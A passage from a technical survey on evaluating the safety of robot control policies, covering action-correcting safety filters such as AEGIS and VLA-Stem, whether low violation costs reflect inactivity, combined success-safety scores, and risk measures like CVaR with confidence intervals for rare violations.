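If the evaluator had used different starting states for the two sets of runs, the totals of 30 violations without the filter and 4 with it would be consistent with a filter that created no violations and with one that created all 4. Even when the starting states match, two runs may differ by chance because many policies choose actions partly at random. Running the policy twice from each state without the filter shows how many "prevented" and "new" violations arise from randomness alone.

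Intervention counts don't measure how often a filter prevents or creates violations. Suppose the filter changed at least one action in 55 of 100 rollouts. In 28 it prevented a violation, in 2 it created one, and in the other 25 it made no difference to whether a violation occurred. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports two filters with almost the same intervention rate on one task, 18.6% and 18.4%, but collision rates of 56% and 46%.

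The number of interventions also depends on the type of filter. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found in experiments that filters that replace an unsafe action with a prepared safe one intervened less often than filters that move it to the nearest safe action. But replacement changed the action more when it did intervene, so a filter that intervenes less often can still make larger changes. Interventions may be more useful in training, where the best results came from penalising the learner each time the filter corrected its action.

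### How AEGIS changes an action

AEGIS uses a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Here $h$ is the distance between the ellipsoids around the hand and the obstacle. At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies a safety condition:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

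The term $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes, and it is negative when the hand approaches. The inequality limits the speed of approach, and the limit falls as the hand gets closer. Hu and colleagues set $\alpha(h) = 10h$, which allows 50 centimetres per second at 5 centimetres away and 10 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre away.

Suppose the policy commands the robot's hand to move straight at a vase with a velocity of 1 (20 centimetres per second). The filter leaves the command alone until the distance falls below 2 centimetres. At 1 centimetre it halves the command, so the hand covers half the remaining distance in the next twentieth of a second. The gap halves again in each following twentieth of a second, so the hand never reaches the vase.

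This guarantee holds only if the ellipsoids fully enclose the hand and the obstacle. The filter doesn't guard the rest of the arm, and it protects only the one obstacle that a vision-language model selects as the most critical.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with the VLA policy π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, in 1,600 episodes. A collision didn't end the episode.

| Test | Collision-free, policy alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, policy alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
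|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, hand can't rotate | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| All tasks, hand can rotate | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks only, hand can rotate | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Success usually rose with the filter, because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles that then blocked the target. Success fell on the long tasks when the hand could rotate. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can take the hand to unfamiliar positions, such as heights rare in the training data, from which the policy doesn't recover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to prevent this by training on more varied demonstrations.

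The benefit also depends on the policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) applied AEGIS to a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned from collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles near the target, the filter raised the average share of collision-free episodes from 64% to 82%, but cut task success from 52% to 32%. The share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free fell from 39% to 28.5%. *SafeDojo* promotes a rival method, so its team may have tuned AEGIS less carefully than the filter's inventors would have, but the drop is large.

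With the filter, even safety got worse on some tasks. When the robot had to put orange juice in a basket, the share of runs without a collision fell from 64% to 40%. When it had to lift a bowl off a cabinet, that share rose from 24% to 66%, but the average number of steps in contact with an obstacle more than doubled, from 22 to 48. The filter would therefore make the bowl task less safe under a cost of 1 per contact step, but safer under a score that counts only whether a run had any violation.

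### Choosing or replacing the action

Two methods from October 2026 change actions in other ways. Feasible-Future Decoding, the method in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, picks a different action from those the policy already considers likely. Its main version, VICS-G, normally lets the robot execute the action the policy sampled. It intervenes mainly when that action would repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision. It then ranks up to 13 candidates by likelihood, recent harm and a rough estimate of whether the robot could still finish the task afterward.

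On Safety-CHORES, VICS-G reduced the mean cost in all six tested combinations of task and policy version, by between 1.9% and 57.5%. The largest reduction was in navigation, where the mean cost fell from 7.97 to 3.39 and success fell from 78.0% to 75.5%. The method's estimate of future options may have contributed little to these reductions. When the team removed only this estimate, the differences in cost and violations could have been due to chance in every combination.

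In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a second learned policy control the robot. This policy loosely follows the path set by the VLA policy's action chunk, and can wait for a moving obstacle or go around it. They argue that correcting actions one at a time ignores the rest of the chunk, which the VLA policy planned for a position the hand no longer occupies.

The researchers compared VLA-Stem with π0.5 alone and with an AEGIS-style filter, which they tuned for each task. The table shows averages across six simulated settings with obstacles, each tested in 3,200 episodes.

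| System | Successful and collision-free | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6% | 74% |
| π0.5 with a filter on the hand | 24% | 29% |
| π0.5 with VLA-Stem | 53% | 21% |

On a real arm, with 15 trials per setting, VLA-Stem reduced collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40%.

Credit for these results is hard to divide between the two policies. The second policy never completed a task when Zou and colleagues trained it without the VLA policy's path, so it depends on that path. But it also raised success at putting objects away from 61% to 71% when there were no obstacles, so it does more than prevent collisions. An intervention count means little here because the second policy issues every action. The distance between the executed path and the path the VLA policy proposed is more informative.

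All three systems also use information that the policy lacks:

| System | What it changes | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The hand's velocity and, in some tests, its rotation | Depth measurements, and the name of an obstacle from a separate model |
| VICS-G | Which of the policy's candidate actions the robot executes | Collisions, failed moves, visible objects, distance to the target, and the simulator's own safety costs |
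| VLA-Stem | Every action, using the policy's path as a guide | The position and size of each obstacle |

Some of the improvement comes from better information. A policy that relies on ordinary camera images may hit a vase because it misjudged the distance, while VLA-Stem received the vase's exact position in simulation. On the real arm, Zou and colleagues needed an extra camera and printed markers to locate obstacles. VICS-G has a particular advantage in simulation because it receives the same kind of safety cost that the evaluation reports. A real robot would need its own way to detect those violations.

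A filter can also use information from the policy. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the filter uses the policy's internal attention to identify the object the policy is targeting for pickup, and stops treating that object as an obstacle. If the policy targets the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting it.

### The units of the action

Ray and colleagues warned in the Safety Gym paper that methods for correcting actions can be sensitive to how those actions are parameterised, meaning what each number in the action represents and how it is scaled. Which safe action is closest to the original depends on how the software measures distance between actions.

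In AEGIS, a command of 1 means 0.2 metres per second for movement and 0.2 radians per second for rotation. Suppose the robot could avoid a vase either by slowing the hand by 0.05 metres per second or by turning it at 0.1 radians per second. Slowing down is the smaller correction, at 0.25 units compared with 0.5 for turning. If a rotation command of 1 meant 1 radian per second, the same turn would be only 0.1 units, and the filter would turn the hand instead, even though the robot, the vase and the policy's intended motion were the same.

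The size of interventions, $D$, also depends on the units. It can be compared between two policies only if they use the same action format, and it is easier to interpret in physical units, such as centimetres of displacement. Ray and colleagues suggested designing action spaces around physical quantities so that, for example, a fixed distance between actions would correspond to a fixed amount of energy.

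The number of interventions also depends on whether an action gives a displacement or a position. Suppose a filter moves the hand 3 centimetres sideways to avoid a vase. If the remaining actions in the chunk are displacements, the hand stays 3 centimetres off its path. If they are positions, the next one pulls the hand back towards the vase and the filter has to intervene again. A policy that uses positions would therefore have more interventions than one that uses displacements, even if both had planned the same path.

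### Should the policy have its own score?

There is a good case for scoring only the system that people will use, with its filter in place. If the filter stops the robot from breaking a vase, no damage has occurred, and someone standing beside the robot is affected only by its actual motion. Testing on real hardware without the filter would also damage objects and perhaps the arm. And if developers trained a policy to work with a filter, removing the filter puts the policy in a situation it was never meant to handle.

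The main argument for also scoring the policy without the filter is that the filter may be absent or fail. Suppose a filter fails to detect the obstacle in one rollout out of ten, regardless of how the policy behaves. A policy that violates the constraint in 30% of rollouts without the filter would then cause about three violations per 100 rollouts through such failures, and one that violates it in 3% would cause about 0.3. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because clutter that causes errors in the filter may also cause errors in the policy.

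A filter can also make it harder to notice that a policy has gotten worse. If an update raised the policy's own violation rate from 30% to 45%, the rate with the filter on might rise only from 4% to 6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 rollouts.

Someone may also move the policy to a robot with a different filter or none. The system's score of 4% is weak evidence of the violation rate on that robot, and the results for AEGIS with two policies show that a filter's benefit doesn't transfer reliably either. The policy's own score is more relevant, but it still depends on the original robot's action scaling, clipping and controller. An evaluator should report these alongside the 30% and measure the rate again on the new robot before anyone relies on it.

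## Does a low cost show safe behaviour or little activity?

A robot that never moves has a constraint-violation cost of zero, unless the scene starts with a violation or a moving hazard reaches the robot. A robot that carefully completes its task can also have a cost of zero. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to know what each robot achieved and how much it moved.

### Four outcomes

Lyu and colleagues classify each rollout as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. A rollout is unsafe if it contains at least one violation. Every rollout of a motionless robot is a safe failure, but so is a rollout in which a robot searches carefully for a cup and runs out of time.

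Fan and colleagues report three figures for each policy, which are enough to calculate the rates of all four outcomes. In the kitchen tasks, for example, π0 succeeded in 32.4% of rollouts. Unsafe successes made up 12.3% of all rollouts, so safe successes made up 20.1%. Since 44.1% of rollouts had no violation, 24.0% were safe failures, and the remaining 43.6% were unsafe failures. More than half of π0's violation-free rollouts were therefore failures, compared with about an eighth for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the policy with the highest success rate.

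An average cost also depends on which rollouts it covers. Suppose three policies each attempt 100 tasks:

| Policy | Successes | Average cost of a success | Average cost of a failure | Average cost of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 10 | 7.3 |

When B fails, the robot stands still. When C fails, it keeps bumping into things until time runs out. B and C have the same average cost among successes, which is lower than A's. Over all rollouts, B has by far the lowest cost, although it completes only a third as many tasks as A.

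Averaging cost over successful rollouts also favours a policy that succeeds only in easy scenes, because its average excludes the difficult scenes. Comparing two policies only on starting states from which both succeeded removes this advantage, though it leaves fewer rollouts to compare.

Which policy looks safer can depend on whether violations are counted only in successful rollouts or in all rollouts. On LIBERO-Object, a set of tabletop tasks about putting groceries in a basket, 0% of OpenVLA-7B's successful rollouts were unsafe, compared with 2% of π0.5's. But OpenVLA-7B violated a rule in 14.5% of all its rollouts, and every violation occurred in a rollout that failed. π0.5 succeeded every time, so its overall violation rate was also 2%.

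### Cost and movement in simulated driving

A study of simulated driving provides evidence that low costs can come from inactivity. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving policies with a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty for cost. They added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The bonus was larger when the scene matched descriptions of safe driving. The policies received numerical readings, not images.

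In the hardest MetaDrive setting, with the densest traffic and largest map, the bonus reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4%. The comparison covers ten training runs per method, each tested in 50 episodes. But 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had zero cost and a return (total reward) below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. These episodes came mostly from two training runs. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that passive driving may explain part of the improvement.

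If we remove these low-return episodes from both groups, the shares of episodes with a cost above 100 become 27.2% and 33.3%, so about half the difference remains. This is a rough guide, because the car may have been passive in the scenes where driving was most dangerous.

They also point to a correlation of −0.995 between average return and average cost across 36 training runs, and suggest that lower cost may reflect less movement. The correlation doesn't show this by itself, because it means that runs with lower costs had higher returns, which could happen whether the car was parked or driven well. Across the three settings, return fell by nearly five points for each extra unit of cost, so the reward apparently penalises many of the same events as the cost. A parked car would presumably have a cost of zero and a return near zero, which is better than the average returns in the hardest setting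 (−653 without the bonus and −468 with it).

Their second test measured movement directly. A simulated racing car had to follow a walled track with barriers and seven goals, and no policy reached the first goal in 1,000 episodes. Across six training methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with average distance travelled and 0.991 with average progress towards the goal. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost on this track largely reflects less movement.

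Distance explains only part of the difference in cost. Cars trained with ordinary PPO travelled about 2.5 times as far as those trained with the full CLIP method, but their cost was about 22 times as high. The barriers are denser near the goals, so cars that got further probably met more of them. Across individual episodes, the correlation between distance and cost was only 0.38. One untrained policy, which the team excluded from its averages, had a cost of 308 without travelling especially far, so incompetence can lead to a high cost rather than to inactivity.

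### Do failing VLA policies stand still?

Tetteh and Fleming penalised cost during training, which gave their policies an incentive to move less. Most VLA policies are trained without such a penalty, so they have less incentive to stay still.

In 18,000 simulated rollouts, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. Part of this gap arises because kitchen tasks have more failures and more violations than tabletop tasks. Their published averages imply that violations occurred in about 56% of failures and 19% of successes on tabletops, and in about 57% and 46% in kitchens. Failed rollouts also usually continue until time runs out, which leaves more time for a violation. The figures show that failing robots are often active enough to violate a constraint, but not that they are rougher at every moment.

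Fan and colleagues also checked for inactivity directly, by looking for rollouts in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task suite. The highest share of such rollouts was 7.2%, for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 in the kitchen. Excluding these rollouts changed the share of safe rollouts by at most 3.8 percentage points in any combination.

This check is weak because a robot that brushes the counter once and then freezes would pass. A stricter check would record how far the hand travelled, how long it kept moving and whether it came close to the target object. HazardArena already logs the last of these for hazardous tasks.

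The concern that a low cost reflects little activity is more serious for VLA policies trained to reduce cost. The safety-trained policy of Zhang and colleagues succeeded slightly more often than FLaRe on all three of their household tasks, with less than a fifth of FLaRe's cost. Giving up on tasks is therefore unlikely to explain much of the reduction.

### When the task is impossible

A success rate doesn't help when the task can't be completed, for instance because the object isn't in the house, since every rollout then fails, whether it is safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues include such situations in what they call "extreme failure safety", and report that safety training drastically reduced the severity of unsafe incidents.

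A lower cost on an impossible task is a real benefit because the robot hits the furniture less. But the robot might have searched every room without hitting anything, or stayed where it started. Stopping is often right once the robot has good evidence that the task is impossible, but a robot that stops without looking would also be useless when the object is there.

An evaluator can test this by pairing each impossible task with a possible one that has the same home, instruction and starting position. If the robot searches carefully in both and finds the object when it is present, its low cost is good evidence of safe movement. If it barely moves in either, the low cost is little evidence of how it would behave on the way to an object. Recording the distance travelled and the rooms visited would distinguish the two cases.

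### Do more capable policies violate less?

Lyu and colleagues found that stronger policies were also safer. The table gives their results for the four fully tested policies. The last column is a combined score, explained below.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Normalised cost | Safety-adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
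| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The share of successes that were unsafe rose from 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT to 37.5% for ACT, and the share of failures that were unsafe rose from 29% to 54%. Doing less therefore did not make the weaker policies safer.

Fan and colleagues found a much weaker relation. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of policies and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. Within a task suite, tau between success and safety was 0.34, so the two rankings agreed on about two-thirds of pairs. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five suites.

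Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine kitchen policies, at 81.9%, but ranked sixth by share of rollouts without a violation. Its share was 50.1% and the highest was 53.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 900 rollouts per policy. It matters more that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but was no safer by this measure.

The two teams emphasise different measures, which explains part of the disagreement. If we rank the kitchen policies by safe successes, as Lyu and colleagues do, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 comes first with 44.2%. But ranking Lyu and colleagues' policies by rollouts without a violation doesn't change their order (79%, 64%, 58% and 51%). The choice of measure therefore explains Xiaomi-Robotics-1's low rank but not the rest of the disagreement between the two benchmarks.

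To see what else might explain it, let $s$ be a policy's success rate, $u_S$ the share of its successes that are unsafe and $u_F$ the share of its failures that are unsafe. Its overall violation rate is

$$v = s\,u_S + (1-s)\,u_F.$$

If $u_S$ and $u_F$ stay the same, turning failures into successes reduces violations only to the extent that $u_S$ is lower than $u_F$. In the kitchens, where $u_S$ is 46% and $u_F$ is 57%, raising success from 43% to 82% would reduce the violation rate by only about 4 percentage points. With the tabletop rates, the same improvement would reduce it by about 14 points.

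In Lyu and colleagues' results, the policies differ mainly in $u_S$ and $u_F$. If ACT succeeded as often as OpenVLA-OFT but kept its own values of $u_S$ and $u_F$, its violation rate would fall only from 49% to 46%. OpenVLA-OFT's rate is 21%, mainly because it has fewer violations in both successes and failures.

The choice of policies may account for some of this. OpenVLA-OFT builds on a large pretrained vision-language model, while ACT is a simpler imitation policy, so better vision and control could improve both success and safety. The kitchen policies are probably more alike. Four policies are also a small sample, and two unrelated rankings of four would be identical by chance one time in 24.

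Part of the difference probably also comes from the tasks. Lyu and colleagues placed hazards in their scenes, so a policy with good perception and steering can avoid them and still finish. In the kitchens, most violations are hard contacts or tilted objects, which can happen as part of the task itself. A policy that picks up more objects has more chances to tilt them. Testing the same policies on both benchmarks would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

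### Tasks on which every success is unsafe

In some tasks, violations seem to be built into success. The smallest share of unsafe successes that any policy achieved was above zero on 26 of the 58 tasks that Fan and colleagues compared, and at least 20% on 15 of them. The four tasks mentioned earlier, where it was above 50%, were:

- moving an object from a drawer to a counter (100%);
- a tabletop task that involves turning a knob (89.5%);
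- moving an object from a counter to a cabinet (76.7%);
- turning on a microwave (57.1%).

On the drawer task, the only attempts without violations were failures, so a motionless robot would have had the best safety score. Including such tasks in an average penalises policies for learning to complete them.

A share of zero doesn't show that a task is easy to do safely, because it is the lowest of many results and could have occurred by chance. If 18 policies each had 20 successes on a task, and each success had a 10% chance of being unsafe, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one policy had no unsafe successes.

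Whether the policy or the task is at fault depends partly on which rules apply. On the knob and microwave tasks, the rules about tilting, slipping and moving bystander objects are switched off. No policy violated the torque rule, so the violations must be excessive contact force or the arm touching itself. Pressing a real microwave button doesn't require 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram sack, so the task doesn't require the violation. The simulator may, however, exaggerate the force of a brief impact.

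Fan and colleagues suggest that the task specification may need changing when every policy succeeds only through contact that breaks a rule. But the policies might also share a fault, for instance because they learned from similar demonstrations. To tell which is the case, an evaluator could use the motion-planner check described for hazard zones, or ask a careful human operator to complete the task within the limits. If the planner or the operator succeeds reliably, the problem is in the policies or their training data. If neither does, the evaluator should change the task or the rule. The demonstrations are worth scoring too, since a policy trained to copy forceful movements will probably reproduce them.

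Until someone does this, a benchmark should publish its safety scores with and without these tasks. Dropping the tasks entirely would hide forces that might damage a real kitchen.

### Combining success and safety in one score

The simplest score that a motionless robot can't exploit is the rate of safe success. Lyu and colleagues also calculate a safety-adjusted success rate, which reduces the value of each safe success according to its cost:

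$$\text{SASR}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[S_i \land \neg V_i]\, \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{C_i}{T_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ means that rollout $i$ succeeded and $V_i$ means that it contained a violation, while $C_i$ is its cumulative cost and $T_i$ is its length. A safe success can still have a cost because the cost begins in the warning zone. With $\lambda = 1$, which Lyu and colleagues use, a safe success adds 1 to the sum if it has no cost and 0.82 if its average cost is 0.2 per step. Rollouts that fail or contain a violation add 0.

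The score therefore treats all failures and all unsafe successes alike. If two policies succeed safely in 40% of rollouts, with equal costs, they have the same score even if one stands still in the remaining rollouts and the other hits someone. Dividing by the rollout's length also rewards idling, as it does for any cost per step.

Rankings can also depend on $\lambda$. Suppose policy A succeeds safely in 50% of rollouts and policy B in 40%, and the average cost per step in each rollout is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. B scores higher at $\lambda = 1$, but A scores higher for any $\lambda$ below about 0.56.

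The published figures for ACT are also hard to reconcile. Even allowing for rounding, the drop from 20% safe success to a score of 0.12 implies that ACT's safe successes had an average cost of at least 0.44 per step. But its normalised cost over all rollouts is only 0.39, and safe successes would normally have a lower cost than rollouts with violations. The table and the formula may normalise cost differently.

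Lyu and colleagues use the combined score only as a secondary summary and rely mainly on the four outcomes. One of these, safe failure, still includes both careful attempts and rollouts in which the robot did not move. OpenVLA-OFT, the safest of their four policies, had the highest share of safe failures, at 37%. A record of how far the arm moved in those rollouts would show how many were real attempts.

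## How should cost be summarised over many rollouts?

Suppose an evaluator runs two policies for 100 rollouts each. Policy A has an episodic cost of 5 every time. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 95 rollouts and 100 in the other five. Both have a mean cost of 5, so a constraint on expected cost doesn't distinguish between them. But B exceeds a cost of 25 in 5% of rollouts, while A never does, and the mean cost of B's worst five rollouts is 20 times that of A's.

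The mean is the right figure if only the total matters. Over 1,000 rollouts, either policy would accumulate a cost of about 5,000, and someone who replaces broken glasses at a fixed price would have no reason to prefer one. The mean is a poor figure if one rollout with a cost of 100 does more harm than 20 rollouts with a cost of 5 each. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would get into a self-driving car after hearing that on average it does not crash. They don't recommend judging by the worst case either, because a car that must never crash would never leave the garage.

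### Four alternatives to the mean

Let $C$ be the episodic cost, $d$ the budget, and $\beta$ the fraction of worst rollouts that concerns the evaluator, such as 0.05.

- A chance constraint limits the probability of a high-cost rollout: $P(C > d) \le \beta$.
- A quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is the lowest cost that at most a fraction $\beta$ of rollouts exceed: $\text{VaR}_\beta(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \beta\}$.
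- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\beta$ of rollouts: $\text{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta \text{VaR}_u(C)\,du$.
- The maximum is the cost of the single worst rollout.

| Summary | A | B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | How the cost is spread over rollouts |
| Share above 25 | 0% | 5% | How far a rollout goes above 25 |
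| Quantile, $\beta = 0.05$ | 5 | 0 | How bad the worst 5% are |
| Quantile, $\beta = 0.04$ | 5 | 100 | How bad the worst 4% are |
| CVaR, $\beta = 0.05$ | 5 | 100 | The other 95% |
| CVaR, $\beta = 0.10$ | 5 | 50 | The other 90% |
| Maximum | 5 | 100 | How often high costs occur |

With $\beta = 0.05$, the quantile makes B look safer than A. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.04 makes B's quantile jump from 0 to 100. B's CVaR changes gradually, from 100 at 5% to 83 at 6% and 50 at 10%.

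Requiring the quantile to be at most $d$ is the same as imposing the chance constraint. CVaR is never lower than the quantile, so a policy that keeps its CVaR within a limit also satisfies the matching chance constraint, as Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-Aware Robotics*. The reverse doesn't hold. B's cost exceeds the limit of 25 in exactly 5% of rollouts, which a chance constraint with $\beta = 0.05$ allows, even though B's CVaR is four times the limit.

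The maximum cost tends to rise with the number of rollouts, so a policy can look worse because the evaluator tested it more. If a policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of rollouts, a test of 20 rollouts has an 18% chance of including at least one of these rollouts, and a test of 200 has an 87% chance.

### Calculating CVaR when most costs are zero

Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced CVaR in 2000, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, as a way to limit large losses on investments. A common shortcut for computing it is to average all the costs at or above the quantile. This works for costs that vary continuously, but robot costs are often mostly zeros. For B with $\beta = 0.10$, the quantile is 0, so the shortcut averages all the rollouts and gives 5, the ordinary mean. Averaging only the costs above the quantile gives 100. The correct answer is 50, because the worst ten rollouts are five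 that cost 100 and five that cost 0.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, handled such cases by averaging over exactly the worst fraction, even if that means counting part of a rollout. For example, the worst 5% of 50 rollouts is 2.5 rollouts. If the three highest costs are 40, 20 and 10, the CVaR is $(40 + 20 + 0.5 \times 10)/2.5 = 26$.

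Papers also label the fraction differently. Rockafellar and Uryasev would call the average of the worst 5% the CVaR at 0.95, while Akella and colleagues would call it the CVaR at 0.05.

### The case for coherent measures

To argue for CVaR in robotics, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do. They then ask what rules a sensible deposit would follow. Four of their rules define what finance calls a coherent risk measure:

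- If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the deposit by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- The deposit for two costs together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

The quantile breaks the last rule. Suppose a robot touches a hot pan in 4% of rollouts and hits a shelf in a different 4%, at a cost of 100 each time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the quantile is 0 for each hazard but 100 for their total. An evaluator who checked each hazard separately would see two zeros, although 8% of rollouts contain a serious violation. The CVaR is 80 for each hazard and 100 for the total, which satisfies the rule.

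Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One robot has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and 10 billion with the same probabilities. For $\beta = 0.3$, the quantiles are 2 and 1.99, so the second robot looks slightly safer.

They also reject adding the variance to the mean, a popular way to penalise unpredictable costs. If one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations, the first is never worse. But the first has a higher mean plus variance, 3.75 compared with 3.44, because its costs are more spread out, so a small spread alone does not show that a controller is safe.

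These rules exclude the quantile and the variance penalty, but they don't determine $\beta$ or show that CVaR is better than the mean or the maximum, which also satisfy all of them. They also assume that costs are in money, while most robot benchmarks count steps. CVaR can't correct a cost that measures the wrong thing.

### Training on the average or the tail

Policies trained to keep their average cost within a budget can still exceed it often. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022; not the Safety-CHORES group) tested several on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each finished policy for 100 episodes. They report that policies from three algorithms that constrain expected cost satisfied the constraint, but about half the episodes exceeded the limit. Their evidence that the constraint was satisfied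 is a median cost below 25, which means that no more than half the episodes exceeded the limit but doesn't guarantee that the mean was below it.

An algorithm can constrain the CVaR instead. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main technical result makes this practical:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C - z)\big] \right\}$$

The algorithm adjusts $z$ along with the policy and the penalty multiplier. The best $z$ is the quantile. Rollouts that cost less than $z$ add no penalty, and any excess above $z$ is multiplied by $1/\beta$, which is 20 for the worst 5%. In that case only about one rollout in 20 provides information about the tail, so learning is noisy unless the algorithm also learns to predict the distribution of costs.

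In the same Safety Gym tests, WCSAC, which constrains the CVaR, had fewer episodes over the limit but earned much less reward. The team's own algorithm kept most episodes within the limit and still earned a competitive reward. It learns the distribution of future costs and, while exploring, picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from several candidates. Its formal constraint is still on the expected cost, so constraining the CVaR isn't the only way to shrink the tail of the cost distribution.

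### The worst trajectories in Safety-CHORES

Zhang and colleagues, who built Safety-CHORES, also constrained only the average cost and left CVaR to future work. They nevertheless report that safety training reduced the cost of the worst trajectory to 1/35 of that for FLaRe, the version trained for task success alone, and eliminated trajectories with a cost above 10.

They don't say which task this covers, but it almost certainly doesn't cover all three. The safety-trained policy's average cost was 1.85 for finding an object, 0.37 for picking one up and 8.08 for fetching one. If no fetching trajectory had a cost above 10, at least 81% of them would need to have a cost above zero, and most would need to be close to 10, which is implausible. When the team changed the colours of the rooms, the average for fetching rose to 15.3, so some of those trajectories had costs above 10.

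The claim probably covers only the object-finding task. The team also published correlations between cost and success, with p-values that imply about 189 trajectories. Only the object-finding task had that many test scenes, with 200, while the other two tasks had 171 and 172.

If so, the tail shrank much more than the average, which fell to about a seventh of FLaRe's. A worst cost near 10 would put FLaRe's worst at about 350, and that one trajectory would account for roughly a seventh of FLaRe's total cost on the task. This also suggests why a constraint on the mean could cut the tail, since avoiding a few very high costs is an efficient way to lower the average. But a ratio of two maxima depends on one trajectory from each policy, so a rerun could give a very different ratio. The average of the worst 5%, about ten trajectories, would be more reliable.

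FLaRe's costs were higher when it failed, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. For the safety-trained policy, the correlation was −0.18, and the team concludes that this policy's safety is largely independent of success. But the p-value was 0.014, which is not significant at their 1% cut-off but would be at the more common 5% one, so a weaker link probably remains.

### How much can 200 rollouts establish?

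When most costs are zero and a few are large, the average depends on how many large ones happen to occur. In a test of 20 rollouts, policy B has a 36% chance of recording no cost. In a test of 200, it would typically have between 4 and 16 rollouts with a cost of 100, so the measured mean would usually fall between 2 and 8.

Tail figures are even less certain. The worst 5% of 200 rollouts is ten rollouts, and the worst 1% is two. If one of the ten cost 600 instead of 100, the CVaR would rise by 50 and the mean by only 2.5. Small samples also tend to underestimate CVaR. B's true CVaR for the worst 5% is 100, but a test with only six bad rollouts gives 60. About 45% of 200-rollout tests would have fewer than ten bad rollouts and so underestimate B's CVaR, and no test could overestimate it.

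A test with no violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the probability of no violations in 200 is $(1-p)^{200}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, we set this to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

If a policy violates a constraint in 1.5% of rollouts, a test of 200 rollouts will still show no violations about one time in 20. When $N$ rollouts produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is roughly $3/N$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts without a violation.

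### Wilson intervals and the bootstrap

The textbook 95% interval for a rate is the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$. When $\hat p$ is 0, its width is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Fan and colleagues use Wilson intervals for SafeVLA-Bench, which avoid this problem. A Wilson interval contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ rather than $\hat p$:

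$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With no violations in 200 rollouts, the interval runs from 0 to 1.9%. The upper limit is a little above 1.5%, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. With no violations in 20 rollouts, the upper limit is 16%.

Fan and colleagues use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for the average VSI, their score for the depth of the worst violation, because average severity isn't a simple rate. They draw a random sample of the same size from the recorded rollouts, allowing repeats, and calculate its average. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the averages.

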